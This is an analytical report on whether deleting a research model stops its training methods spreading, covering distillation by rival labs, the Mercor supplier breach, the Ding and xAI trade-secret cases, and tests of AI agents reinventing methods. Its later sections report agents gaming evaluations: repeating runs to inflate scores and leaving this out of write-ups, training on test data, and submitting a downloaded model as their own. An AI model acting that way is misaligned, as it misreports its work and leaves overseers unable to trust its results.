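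The September figures make Lambert's conclusion about DeepSeek outdated, because the company allegedly made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were of the lengths he used, they would contain between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Anthropic says Alibaba used this data to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures.

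The best public evidence that an agent can learn from Claude's trajectories is still the SWE-smith student model. It was very weak at first and improved greatly after training on about 5,000 of them, but it remained well short of the Claude model that produced them. A lab that already has a strong coding agent would gain less from this training. Microsoft has also trained a capable coding agent without using any other company's outputs.

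Later in 2026, Lambert, posting as natolambert, argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation mostly helps at the start of post-training, especially when a lab enters a field where it has little data. Long rounds of reinforcement learning then make up much of the rest of post-training, and their share has grown. He added that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that builders of open models have had trouble replacing their existing teachers with stronger ones.

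Lambert and the US agencies disagree about Kimi K3. The agencies state in their advisory that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Lambert thinks Fable 5 arrived too late to affect it. US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Anthropic's September report also fits Lambert's view better. In it, Anthropic describes Moonshot's requests as going overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models, and mentions attempts on Fable only by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may have evidence that they haven't published.

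Copying probably saved these companies time and gave some of their models a better start in agent work. The public evidence does not show that it was the core of their development, particularly for Moonshot and DeepSeek, which have published a great deal of their own engineering. No comparable outside estimate of the effect exists for Alibaba, which has by far the largest count.

### A model with no customers

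If outsiders never use a research checkpoint, a rival cannot record its actions, have it grade answers or ask it to build environments. This benefit of the proposal may be large for a model like IM1, because persistence and teamwork show up in long trajectories, which customers can save. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public, though it can only report attempts it noticed.

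The protection comes from withholding access, and a lab has it whether or not it later deletes the weights, though deletion makes it permanent.

Safeguards on a public model are a weaker alternative. Zhipu dropped Fable because Anthropic's protections against hacking requests spoiled its results, but then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Anthropic also found that distillation can improve a student model's dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. If so, blocking only dangerous requests would not be enough.

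If a lab uses a checkpoint to train a model it sells, customers could still copy some of the checkpoint's habits through that model, even after the lab has deleted the checkpoint. DeepSeek, for example, used its temporary checkpoints to train R1. Lambert believes that an early version of Claude Sonnet overtook the larger Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from internal Opus checkpoints.

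### Outputs that still reach outsiders

A lab may also publish what an unreleased model produces. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by such a model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Deleting the model would not recall the other 719 manuscripts either.

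The manuscripts would provide little training data. Even at 30,000 tokens each, they would total about 22 million, less than a five-thousandth of Lambert's lower estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax. They also leave out the failed attempts and working that led to them. But a finished proof can serve as a target in much the same way as an accepted repair. The Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of papers have computer-checkable proof code. A rival could take the statement of a theorem from such a paper, have its own model attempt a proof, and use the checking software to assign the reward. The published proof guarantees that the task is possible. Rivals already close behind would benefit most, because their models can prove at least some of the theorems.

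The release also showed other labs roughly how often its method works. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Other labs learned much less about autonomous behaviour, because a mathematics paper doesn't record what an agent did with its tools. For a research checkpoint trained as an agent, it would be riskier to publish complete trajectories, or software repairs together with the tests they pass.

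Staff who use a checkpoint create that kind of material inside the lab. If 25 engineers each gave a checkpoint 20 tasks a day, they would have as many trajectories in ten working days as SWE-smith used to train its student model. A rival can't collect these trajectories by opening false accounts. However, each repair an engineer accepts becomes part of the company's code and can still be used as a training target long after the lab has deleted the checkpoint and its trajectories.

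Deciding whether to give outside evaluators access is harder, because independent scrutiny is one of the reasons to run the experiment. An evaluator who can send the model requests can record its answers, just as a customer can. But the lab knows who the evaluators are, and it can limit their requests and have them work on its computers. Even a small set of transcripts could be useful to a rival, as R1's starter set was to DeepSeek. Contractors who write tasks or grade answers may see similar material, and a breach at their employer can expose it to people who never had access to the model.

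## Leaks through suppliers and staff: Mercor and the trade-secret cases

Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits this kind of contractor: experts in medicine, law, literature and other fields who help produce the data that AI companies use to improve their models. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that hackers had broken into Mercor, which was then three years old and valued at $10 billion. Its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

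### What a lab orders from a supplier

WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) describes Mercor as one of a few firms that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs rely on for training data. Suppose a lab wants an agent that can check hospital bills. The supplier hires people who have done that job to write realistic cases, solve them, and list what a grader should look for in an answer. Moonshot used language models for roughly the same work on K2. The people hired may also grade answers from a model the lab has not released.

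An order like this reveals something about the lab's plans before anyone has written a case, because the lab has to explain in its instructions which skill it wants, how hard the cases should be and what separates a good answer from a poor one. These choices can matter a great deal, as they did in the SWE-smith experiments, so a rival might learn more from the instructions, which are much shorter, than from the cases themselves.

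Still, a supplier sees only part of the recipe. It can do its work without knowing the lab's learning rule or settings, and it may never find out whether its cases improved the model.

### A tampered software component

The breach began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects a program to many companies' AI services. The program needs an access key for each service, so computers that run LiteLLM are a good place to steal keys.

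Programmers usually install such libraries from PyPI, a public index of Python software. VPN Central's *Mercor confirms cyberattack tied to LiteLLM compromise* reports that two tampered versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, were briefly available there. Both contained code that stole credentials (passwords and access keys). Someone who has an employee's credentials can often sign in as that employee without defeating any other defence. Security researchers call this kind of tampering a supply-chain attack, because it reaches everyone who installs the altered component.

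The Record tentatively attributes the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP. According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats, Mercor was the first organisation to officially acknowledge that TeamPCP's campaign had affected it. Mercor called itself "one of thousands" of affected companies, so the attackers seem unlikely to have chosen it for its information about AI labs. A lab's training data can end up with criminals who weren't looking for it but may sell or publish it.

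### What the hackers took

Mercor confirmed the breach, but Data Phoenix reports that its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, declined to give details of the data or say whether the incident was connected to Lapsus$, an extortion group that claimed to have Mercor's files and posted samples. The samples appear to include data from Slack, an office chat service. Reports of the claimed haul range from hundreds of gigabytes (The Record) to about four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code (SANS). An extortion group has reason to exaggerate, but the samples suggest that it had some of Mercor's data.

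Claims that any lab's training methods leaked are speculative. Fortune mentions unconfirmed online reports that the breach may have compromised some customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) goes further and refers to exposed training methodologies, although its headline describes the secrets only as "at risk".

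The claimed volume doesn't settle the question either. Most of Mercor's source code presumably runs its own business, while a lab's grading instructions might take up a few pages. A small archive with one very valuable document could be worth more to a thief than terabytes of other files, which might contain no useful method.

Meta suspended all its work with Mercor while it investigated. WIRED's two sources called the pause indefinite and said that other labs were reconsidering their own arrangements. OpenAI kept its projects going. According to Benzinga, OpenAI said the breach in no way affected its users' data, but it was still reviewing what had happened to its proprietary datasets, which are what matter for the spread of training methods. The Next Web reports that Anthropic was investigating too, and mentions a class action lawsuit affecting more than 40,000 people.

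A pause like Meta's keeps new material away from a supplier that has just had a breach, but neither a pause nor deleting a model affects the files the supplier already has. If one of Mercor's customers had trained a research checkpoint on Mercor's cases and erased the weights in February, the cases, instructions and experts' solutions could still have been on Mercor's systems a month later, when the tampered versions of LiteLLM appeared. If contractors had graded the checkpoint's answers, samples of those answers could have been there too.

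To extend the deletion to the supplier's copies, the lab would have to get the supplier to erase them and find a way to check. OpenAI had trouble finding every checkpoint on its own machines, and old task files at another company should be harder to track down because the lab doesn't manage the staff there. A lab could avoid the problem by writing the tasks itself or having software generate them, though the tasks would be somewhat worse where the work needs a doctor or a lawyer.

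The breach does not seem to have hurt Mercor much. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported in July that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, but was in talks to double its valuation and had bought another AI-training startup. Labs evidently still want what suppliers like Mercor produce, and a supplier that expects to keep growing after a breach has less reason to spend heavily on preventing the next one.

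Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia and is looking for clients there, including Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. This is ordinary business, and nothing suggests that Mercor would give one client's files to another. But a firm that has spent years learning what American labs consider a good task will presumably write better tasks for its next customer, and this can happen without a hack or a breach of confidentiality.

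### Two thousand pages from Google

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software for the data centres where Google trains large AI models, and the job gave him access to confidential documents about their chips and systems.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* outlines the method alleged in the 2024 indictment. Ding copied material from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files, and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. According to the indictment, this evaded the software that Google uses to detect data leaving its network. It probably worked because such software often looks for known files or confidentiality markings, and text pasted into a new document may match neither.

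He was also patient. The first indictment alleged that he took more than 500 files between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, about three every two days, and a later one alleged more than 1,000. Nobody at Google would have found that amount of data odd, because an engineer can easily send that many documents in normal work. They would be much more likely to notice a copy of R1's weights.

A Chinese startup had offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he told investors the company could replicate Google's supercomputing technology and that he was one of only ten people in the world who could do this. Prosecutors said that when investors asked for more technical detail, he uploaded more documents. While he was in China, somebody else scanned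 his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work.

Google locked him out of its network in late 2023 because it had learned that he had presented the startup to investors in China. By then he had been copying files for about eighteen months, several times as long as OpenAI had IM1 in use. A lab that deleted a research checkpoint after two or three months could easily do so without knowing that someone had been taking its documents.

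The case has since gone through several stages:

- **29 January 2026.** After an 11-day trial, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means theft intended to benefit a foreign government.
- **20 August.** Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The theft convictions stand.
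- **1 September.** Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine, which Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts at $25,000 and Miller (2026) at $2,500.
- **19 October.** The US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and on three entities connected with MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the government accuses them of taking part in the theft or supporting it.

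Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### What Ding's files could do

The files described the hardware and software that Google uses to train models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. The files explained how to build the computing power needed to train an agent, though they gave no instructions for the training itself.

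Nobody showed that the documents helped anyone in practice. Prosecutors argued that they would have let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars. His lawyer replied in closing arguments that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Chhabria thought the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

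This case is good evidence for the objection to the deletion proposal insofar as it shows that confidential methods can leave a large, well-funded company, but it is weak evidence that they then speed up a rival. To turn the designs into chips, Zhisuan would have needed a good deal of money and factories willing to produce them. A lab that already has the hardware and a base model, however, could start using an agent-training recipe within weeks.

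The defence also questioned how secret the documents were. More than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, some carried no confidentiality notice, and Google had published some of the information in patents. The jury convicted Ding anyway. A research checkpoint's recipe could be much better guarded. For example, only a small number of OpenAI's staff used IM1. But nearly everyone who works with shared equipment and software needs access to the documents about it, and a lab would use the same equipment for its next model.

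Ding's files would have been just as useful if Google had deleted every model it trained in 2022, because the files described data centres, which outlast any one model.

### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

The second case is closer to model training, but no court has established the facts. On 28 August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he stole trade secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI says that Li quit three days after selling about $7 million in company shares. It also says that he admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, and admitted trying to conceal it. The complaint describes another simple method, alleging that Li copied files from his work laptop to his own storage.

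xAI sued OpenAI separately that September. It argued that OpenAI wanted information about Grok's development and about advanced training techniques, Konduparty (2026) reports. OpenAI denied this. It said that Li had never worked there, and that it neither wanted xAI's secrets nor had any.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and gave xAI a chance to amend it. She dismissed the amended version for good on 15 June. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Her ruling did not decide whether Li took anything, which is the subject of xAI's separate case against him.

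Deleting one of xAI's models would have made no difference to the alleged theft if Li took information about how xAI trained Grok. Deletion would have helped only if he had taken the weights, but the reported claims against OpenAI concern source code, training techniques and other confidential information.

In the first version of the suit, xAI also pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, but Lin found that this did not amount to misconduct by OpenAI, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. The departures are well documented, but there is no proof that the eight took a particular training method with them. That offers only limited reassurance, because a method that spreads through conversation leaves few traces, and an engineer may not even remember where an idea came from. Eight people from one company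 can also reconstruct together what none of them could alone, since one may remember the settings and another the bugs.

### What people may lawfully take with them

Most people who change employers don't steal anything. In the June ruling, Lin treated asking a new hire about past work as a normal part of recruitment, not as encouragement to steal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

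The US federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out. The Act forbids acquiring such information by theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. It expressly allows reverse engineering and independent discovery, so a rival that arrives at the same training method through its own experiments isn't liable to the first lab under the Act.

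To hold a new employer responsible, a company must prove more than that a departing employee took files. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, explains that xAI had to show that OpenAI received the alleged secrets and used them. Suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and downloaded files are not enough on their own.

An employee's general skill belongs to the employee. Suppose an engineer spends a year studying a research checkpoint trained for persistence, then joins a rival. She may use her improved sense of which rewards invite cheating, but she may not take the code that computed the rewards. A rule like "start with tasks that the model solves about a quarter of the time" falls between the two, and she could remember it without copying any files. It might count as a trade secret if it is specific, valuable and unknown outside the lab, but the lab would still have to find out that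 she had passed it on.

Knowledge of failures is even harder to protect. Under the official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for California's statute, proof that a process will not work can be a trade secret. But the new employer uses this kind of secret by not running an experiment, which is very difficult to prove in court.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, also voids most non-compete agreements under Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Under the federal Act, a court may restrict a person's new job only on evidence that they threaten to misuse secrets, not merely because of what they know.

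A lab in California can therefore require staff to sign confidentiality agreements and sue anyone who takes documents. It can also pay the team that studied a dangerous model to stay, but it can't make them wait a year before joining a competitor. The penalties for theft may not deter everyone. Ding's restitution and fine total about $214,000 at most, far less than the $7 million in shares that Li allegedly sold. Prison, even for less than a year, is probably the stronger deterrent.

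These rules have benefits. They let researchers leave an employer whose safety practices worry them, and a safety researcher who changes jobs takes along protective knowledge, such as how to spot the cheating that OpenAI found in IM1's training. But the rules apply whether or not the model still exists. Deletion might even encourage people to leave, since someone who has spent a year on a model may not want to see it destroyed and may prefer to build the next one at a company that will keep it. Involving few people from the start, and giving each only the part of the recipe they need, is a more useful precaution than deletion. However, it slows the study and leaves fewer colleagues able to notice a mistake.

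### Meetings and messages

Methods can also leak through conversations. On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng, and the accusation remains unproven.

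If the accusation is true, the value of any recording would depend on what the executives discussed. They probably didn't read out settings, but they might well have talked about which training runs had worked and what the company would spend money on next, both of which would help a rival. Deleting a model would not remove anything from such a recording. When a lab meets to decide to delete a dangerous model, somebody will probably explain what made it dangerous.

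The same month, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, and had reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

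No public evidence shows that the messages contained training methods. But staff at any lab write to each other about failed runs and odd results, and the hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 found design information there. A lab may guard its weights and code far more closely than its chat service, but someone who read a few months of an engineering team's messages could learn much of what the code does and why.

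Deleting a model protects against leaks of access to it, such as the one at xAI in 2025. To protect messages about the model in the same way, a lab would have to delete them along with the weights, for instance by setting every channel about a research checkpoint to expire on the same day as the checkpoint. Staff would then lose their record of what they had tried and why.

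## Can another lab reinvent or rerun an undisclosed training method?

Even if a lab prevents every leak described so far, whether through suppliers, copied documents or outside use of the research checkpoint, another developer could still work out the training method from its own experiments. How long that takes is a large part of the method's shelf life, and the strength of the objection depends on that shelf life.

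### Epoch AI's reinvention test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, reports a test of whether AI models can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. The models had never seen the researchers' paper, so Epoch could compare their inventions with a known answer.

The withheld method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. In the billing fault example, the model submits a repair, and a test fails with a message about leap years. Given that message, the model would assign different probabilities to some of the steps it took. SDPO uses these better-informed probabilities as the teacher's and trains the model towards them, so that it is more likely to choose well next time without the message. This resembles DeepSeek's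 on-policy distillation for V4, except that SDPO's teacher is the same model with more information.

Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and cut them off from the internet. Each had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the training and analyse the results until it succeeded or gave up. The target was to beat a strong existing method, and Epoch scored the result as a share of SDPO's improvement over that baseline:

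share = (agent's method − baseline) / (SDPO − baseline)

For example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 53.5 would have a share of 35%. Sol reached that share on a generous assessment. But Sol's method made training much slower, so Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time. It also left out gains from outside the task's rules. Together these changes reduced the share to 15%, and even that seems to have come from older methods that Sol could already draw on. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

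Both models had also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five will on average be about 1.2 points too high, even if the new method has no effect. Their transcripts show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. A lab that used such agents to rediscover a rival's method would have to check every result itself.

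### Models that already knew the answer

While Epoch was preparing the results, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the test by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory. It never named the method in its account of its work, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch then gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original.

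Knowing the method probably helped Astra, but Astra is also a stronger model than Sol, and the test can't separate the two effects. Comparing Fable 5 with and without the paper is fairer because the model is the same. Even with the paper, Fable 5 fell short of SDPO.

Fable 5.1 tried an approach that had worked for somebody else, and dropped it after it failed in its own experiments. An engineer who had run the original would have recognised the early failures as a bug or a bad setting, because she would know what a successful run looks like. If a checkpoint is deleted but the working code and records of past runs remain, they may therefore be worth much more to a rival than a description of the method.

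A lab also needs experience to know where a method works. In the *Agentic-OPD* experiments, a similar kind of self-teaching barely improved on the untrained model. A rival lab that had heard only that self-teaching works could easily have tried it in that setting and concluded that the rumour was false.

### Why an AI agent is a poor stand-in for a rival lab

Sol's 15% is not an estimate of what a competing company would manage. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, its dataset and R1, about 49 times what each agent had. Unlike Epoch's agents, a company can also put a team on the problem for months, read new papers, hire people who have worked on something similar, and study its competitor's product. A lab that has seen a competitor's results also has evidence that a much better method is within reach, which the agents lacked.

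All of these differences favour the human lab, so the test probably understates how easily such a lab could reinvent a method. It also covers only one method, and others may be far easier or harder to find. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have, so the result could soon be out of date.

Agents may do better at problems that allow many small improvements and give a quick, clear score than at reinventing SDPO, which required a less obvious idea. The AI company Prime Intellect gave agents the NanoGPT speedrun, a benchmark for training a small language model as fast as possible. The winning changes are mostly refinements, such as limits on the size of each update or a learning rate that stays high for longer. A training recipe contains many such refinements, so a rival with good agents could recover some of them without learning what the originator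 did.

### From o1 to R1 in 130 days

Reasoning models show how quickly human labs can follow. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length before answering, and that accuracy improved with more training and more time to think. But OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users and did not publish the training method.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the first version of o1. Raschka (2026) also finds a lag of 130 days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using benchmark scores. He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first proprietary model that had scored at least as well.

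According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several other labs produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the approach about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins like Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not its exact architecture or training details. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, so the missing details still mattered.

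R1 is an imperfect example of reinvention. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the learning rule it used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. By the end of that year it also had a strong base model, whose training data included some text generated by OpenAI's models. So the 130 days are how long a well-prepared lab needed once it knew the approach worked, possibly with help from a competitor's output. A lab without DeepSeek's preparation would have needed longer.

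The 130 days also start with a public announcement, and OpenAI must have had the method for some time before that. If a lab keeps a research checkpoint secret, other labs may not start looking for the method behind it until they hear that the checkpoint exists.

### Is knowing that it works most of the secret?

In 2023, before o1, a participant in an online forum discussion thought that training cutting-edge models without releasing them could be a good strategy, but expected information about the models to leak. The participant argued that knowing something is possible is usually most of what a rival needs. But the participant also thought AI was attracting so much attention that other developers would try the same things anyway, in which case a leak about what a model can do might make little difference.

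The same participant concluded that the answer depends on the method. A rival that hears of a success knows enough to repeat it if there is an obvious way to do the task. If the originator found a clever trick, hearing of the success doesn't reveal the trick, though it may prompt hundreds of capable people to look for it.

Learning which research direction worked can save another lab most of the time it needs to reproduce a method, if the right settings are quick to find. Suppose a lab has ten equally promising directions, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. If it tests them in random order, it will need 5.5 months on average to reach the right one. A lab that hears which direction worked can start there and save 4.5 months. If finding the right settings then takes another six months, the total falls from 11.5 months to seven. If the settings take two weeks, the total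 falls from about six months to about one and a half.

Reasoning models were closer to the two-week case, because DeepSeek's basic method for R1-Zero was simple. SDPO seems closer to a trick, and even models with the details had trouble getting it to work.

A model like IM1 probably falls somewhere in between. Many developers already train agents on long tasks, so nobody would be surprised that longer tasks and more training make an agent more persistent. How to train agents to collaborate is less obvious, because when hundreds of them contribute to one result, the developer has to decide how much credit each should get. A rival who reads that IM1's agents learned to work together still has to solve that problem.

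A lab that wants credit for deleting a dangerous model has to tell outsiders about the deletion. But announcing that a new kind of training produced a model too autonomous to keep would point rivals toward the method. The lab could announce the deletion and say little about the training, although outsiders would then have less reason to believe the study was worth doing.

### What a recipe saves

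A developer that obtains the whole recipe doesn't have to choose a research direction or repeat the originator's experiments. If the originator spends E on experiments and F on the final training run, it pays E + F in total. The recipient pays F plus a, the cost of adjusting the recipe to its own hardware, data and base model, so it saves E − a.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs for its released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

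Denain and Wu also estimated that final runs took 22.6% of the budget at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller companies. Neither company had OpenAI's recipe, but both could learn from other labs' publications and products.

The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that every developer spends $0.5 billion on its final run, and that the recipient, who has the full recipe, repeats a tenth of the originator's experiments.

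| Developer | Experiments and other research ($bn) | Final run ($bn) | Total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originator, with OpenAI's 2024 split | 4.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Follower with Z.ai's split | 3.57 | 0.50 | 4.07 |
| Follower with MiniMax's split | 1.71 | 0.50 | 2.21 |
| Recipient of the full recipe | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

In this example, the recipe saves its recipient $4.05 billion, about four-fifths of the full $5 billion that a thief would save by taking the weights. Deletion rules out theft of the weights, but the recipe can still be stolen. The comparison doesn't count the time the recipient's training run would take.

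The example probably exaggerates the saving. OpenAI's $4.5 billion paid for work on many models, including future ones, and a rival copying one model would not have needed to spend all of it. Epoch AI based the estimate on press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, so spending for the last months of the year was a projection. It also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, and without that family of models its share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu therefore consider the evidence on followers inconclusive. The figures do suggest that companies a few months behind the frontier still run many of their own experiments, so what they learn from other labs is far from a complete recipe.

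### Chips, money and data

Even a recipient with the full recipe has to pay for the final run, F, and some companies can't. In the year that Denain and Wu examined, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development, and Z.ai spent $216 million. The total, $357 million, is less than the cost of the final run in the example.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as these two companies combined. It doubts that copying methods can make up for that gap, partly because the larger labs copy too. Training on a stronger model's outputs helps more, but probably shrinks the gap only several-fold. Even a lab that learned everything about a new model on the day of its release might need three months for its own training run, while the leader kept improving its models.

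Nathan Lambert similarly argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term course of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because companies need real revenue from AI to attract further investment. He rejects the idea that China is sure to catch up. On this view, a Chinese lab may have researchers who could carry out a stolen recipe but lack the income to do so at full scale or to repeat it for the next model.

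A lab short of chips can rent them in other countries, though this may be getting harder. The newsletter ChinaTalk, cited by Lambert (2026) in *Podcast #21*, predicted in November that a US rule on remote access would slow China's AI.

Higher pay also helps American labs attract people who could make an incomplete recipe work. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. A smaller lab can still have a few such people, and DeepSeek evidently does.

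Data may be the hardest part to replace, because some of it comes from running a popular product. Lambert thinks closed labs may be able to pull ahead in one area by applying reinforcement learning directly to their users' feedback. A recipient could copy the software but would still need the users. Developers that publish their weights also tend to withhold their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of 16 notable open releases includes the data recipe that the formal definition of open-source AI requires.

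These limits matter much less if the recipient only needs the agentic training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero cost about $202,000 because the company already had V3-Base. Kimi K3's weights are now public, so a developer doesn't need to train a base model. The developer still needs hardware for long agent runs, but this should cost far less than the $500 million in the example.

### Could AI agents do the engineering?

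If AI agents could carry out a recipe by themselves, a recipient would need fewer skilled engineers. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested a simple form of this in *PostTrainBench*. They gave an agent a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, a benchmark to improve on, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100 GPU, but no starter code or training data. They used four base models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, programming, tool use, creative writing and health advice.

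| Model tested | Weighted average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Base models, without examples in the prompt | 7.5 |
| Base models, with a few examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Models trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent | 23.2 |
| The developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1 |

The second row matters because it involves no training. A base model can often produce the right answer but gives it in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt correct this. Much of the best agent's improvement could also have come from correcting the format.

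Agents did better when they had one narrow goal. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software tools, against 67% for Google's own version. Google had to make its model good at many things, while the agent could ignore everything except the test. But a developer that wants one dangerous skill also has a narrow goal, so it might get the same advantage.

Every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents also tried reinforcement learning, always using GRPO after a first round of fine-tuning. Rank and colleagues note that this follows the pipeline DeepSeek established with R1. By early 2026, then, agents sometimes applied a published recipe without being told to.

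The agents also cheated. Opus 4.6 had the best average score and the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs, mostly training on test material. After repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted a finished model from the internet instead of one it had trained. A developer that gave its training method to such agents might get a model that scored well on its tests but worked badly in use.

These results date from March, and the agents have improved since. Opus 4.6 had scored more than double the 9.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months earlier. The newsletter Smol AI (2026) reports that two GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 on a five-hour version of the test, though they still relied on narrow strategies and sometimes fitted their training too closely to the test. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol also post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, on its own from fairly vague instructions.

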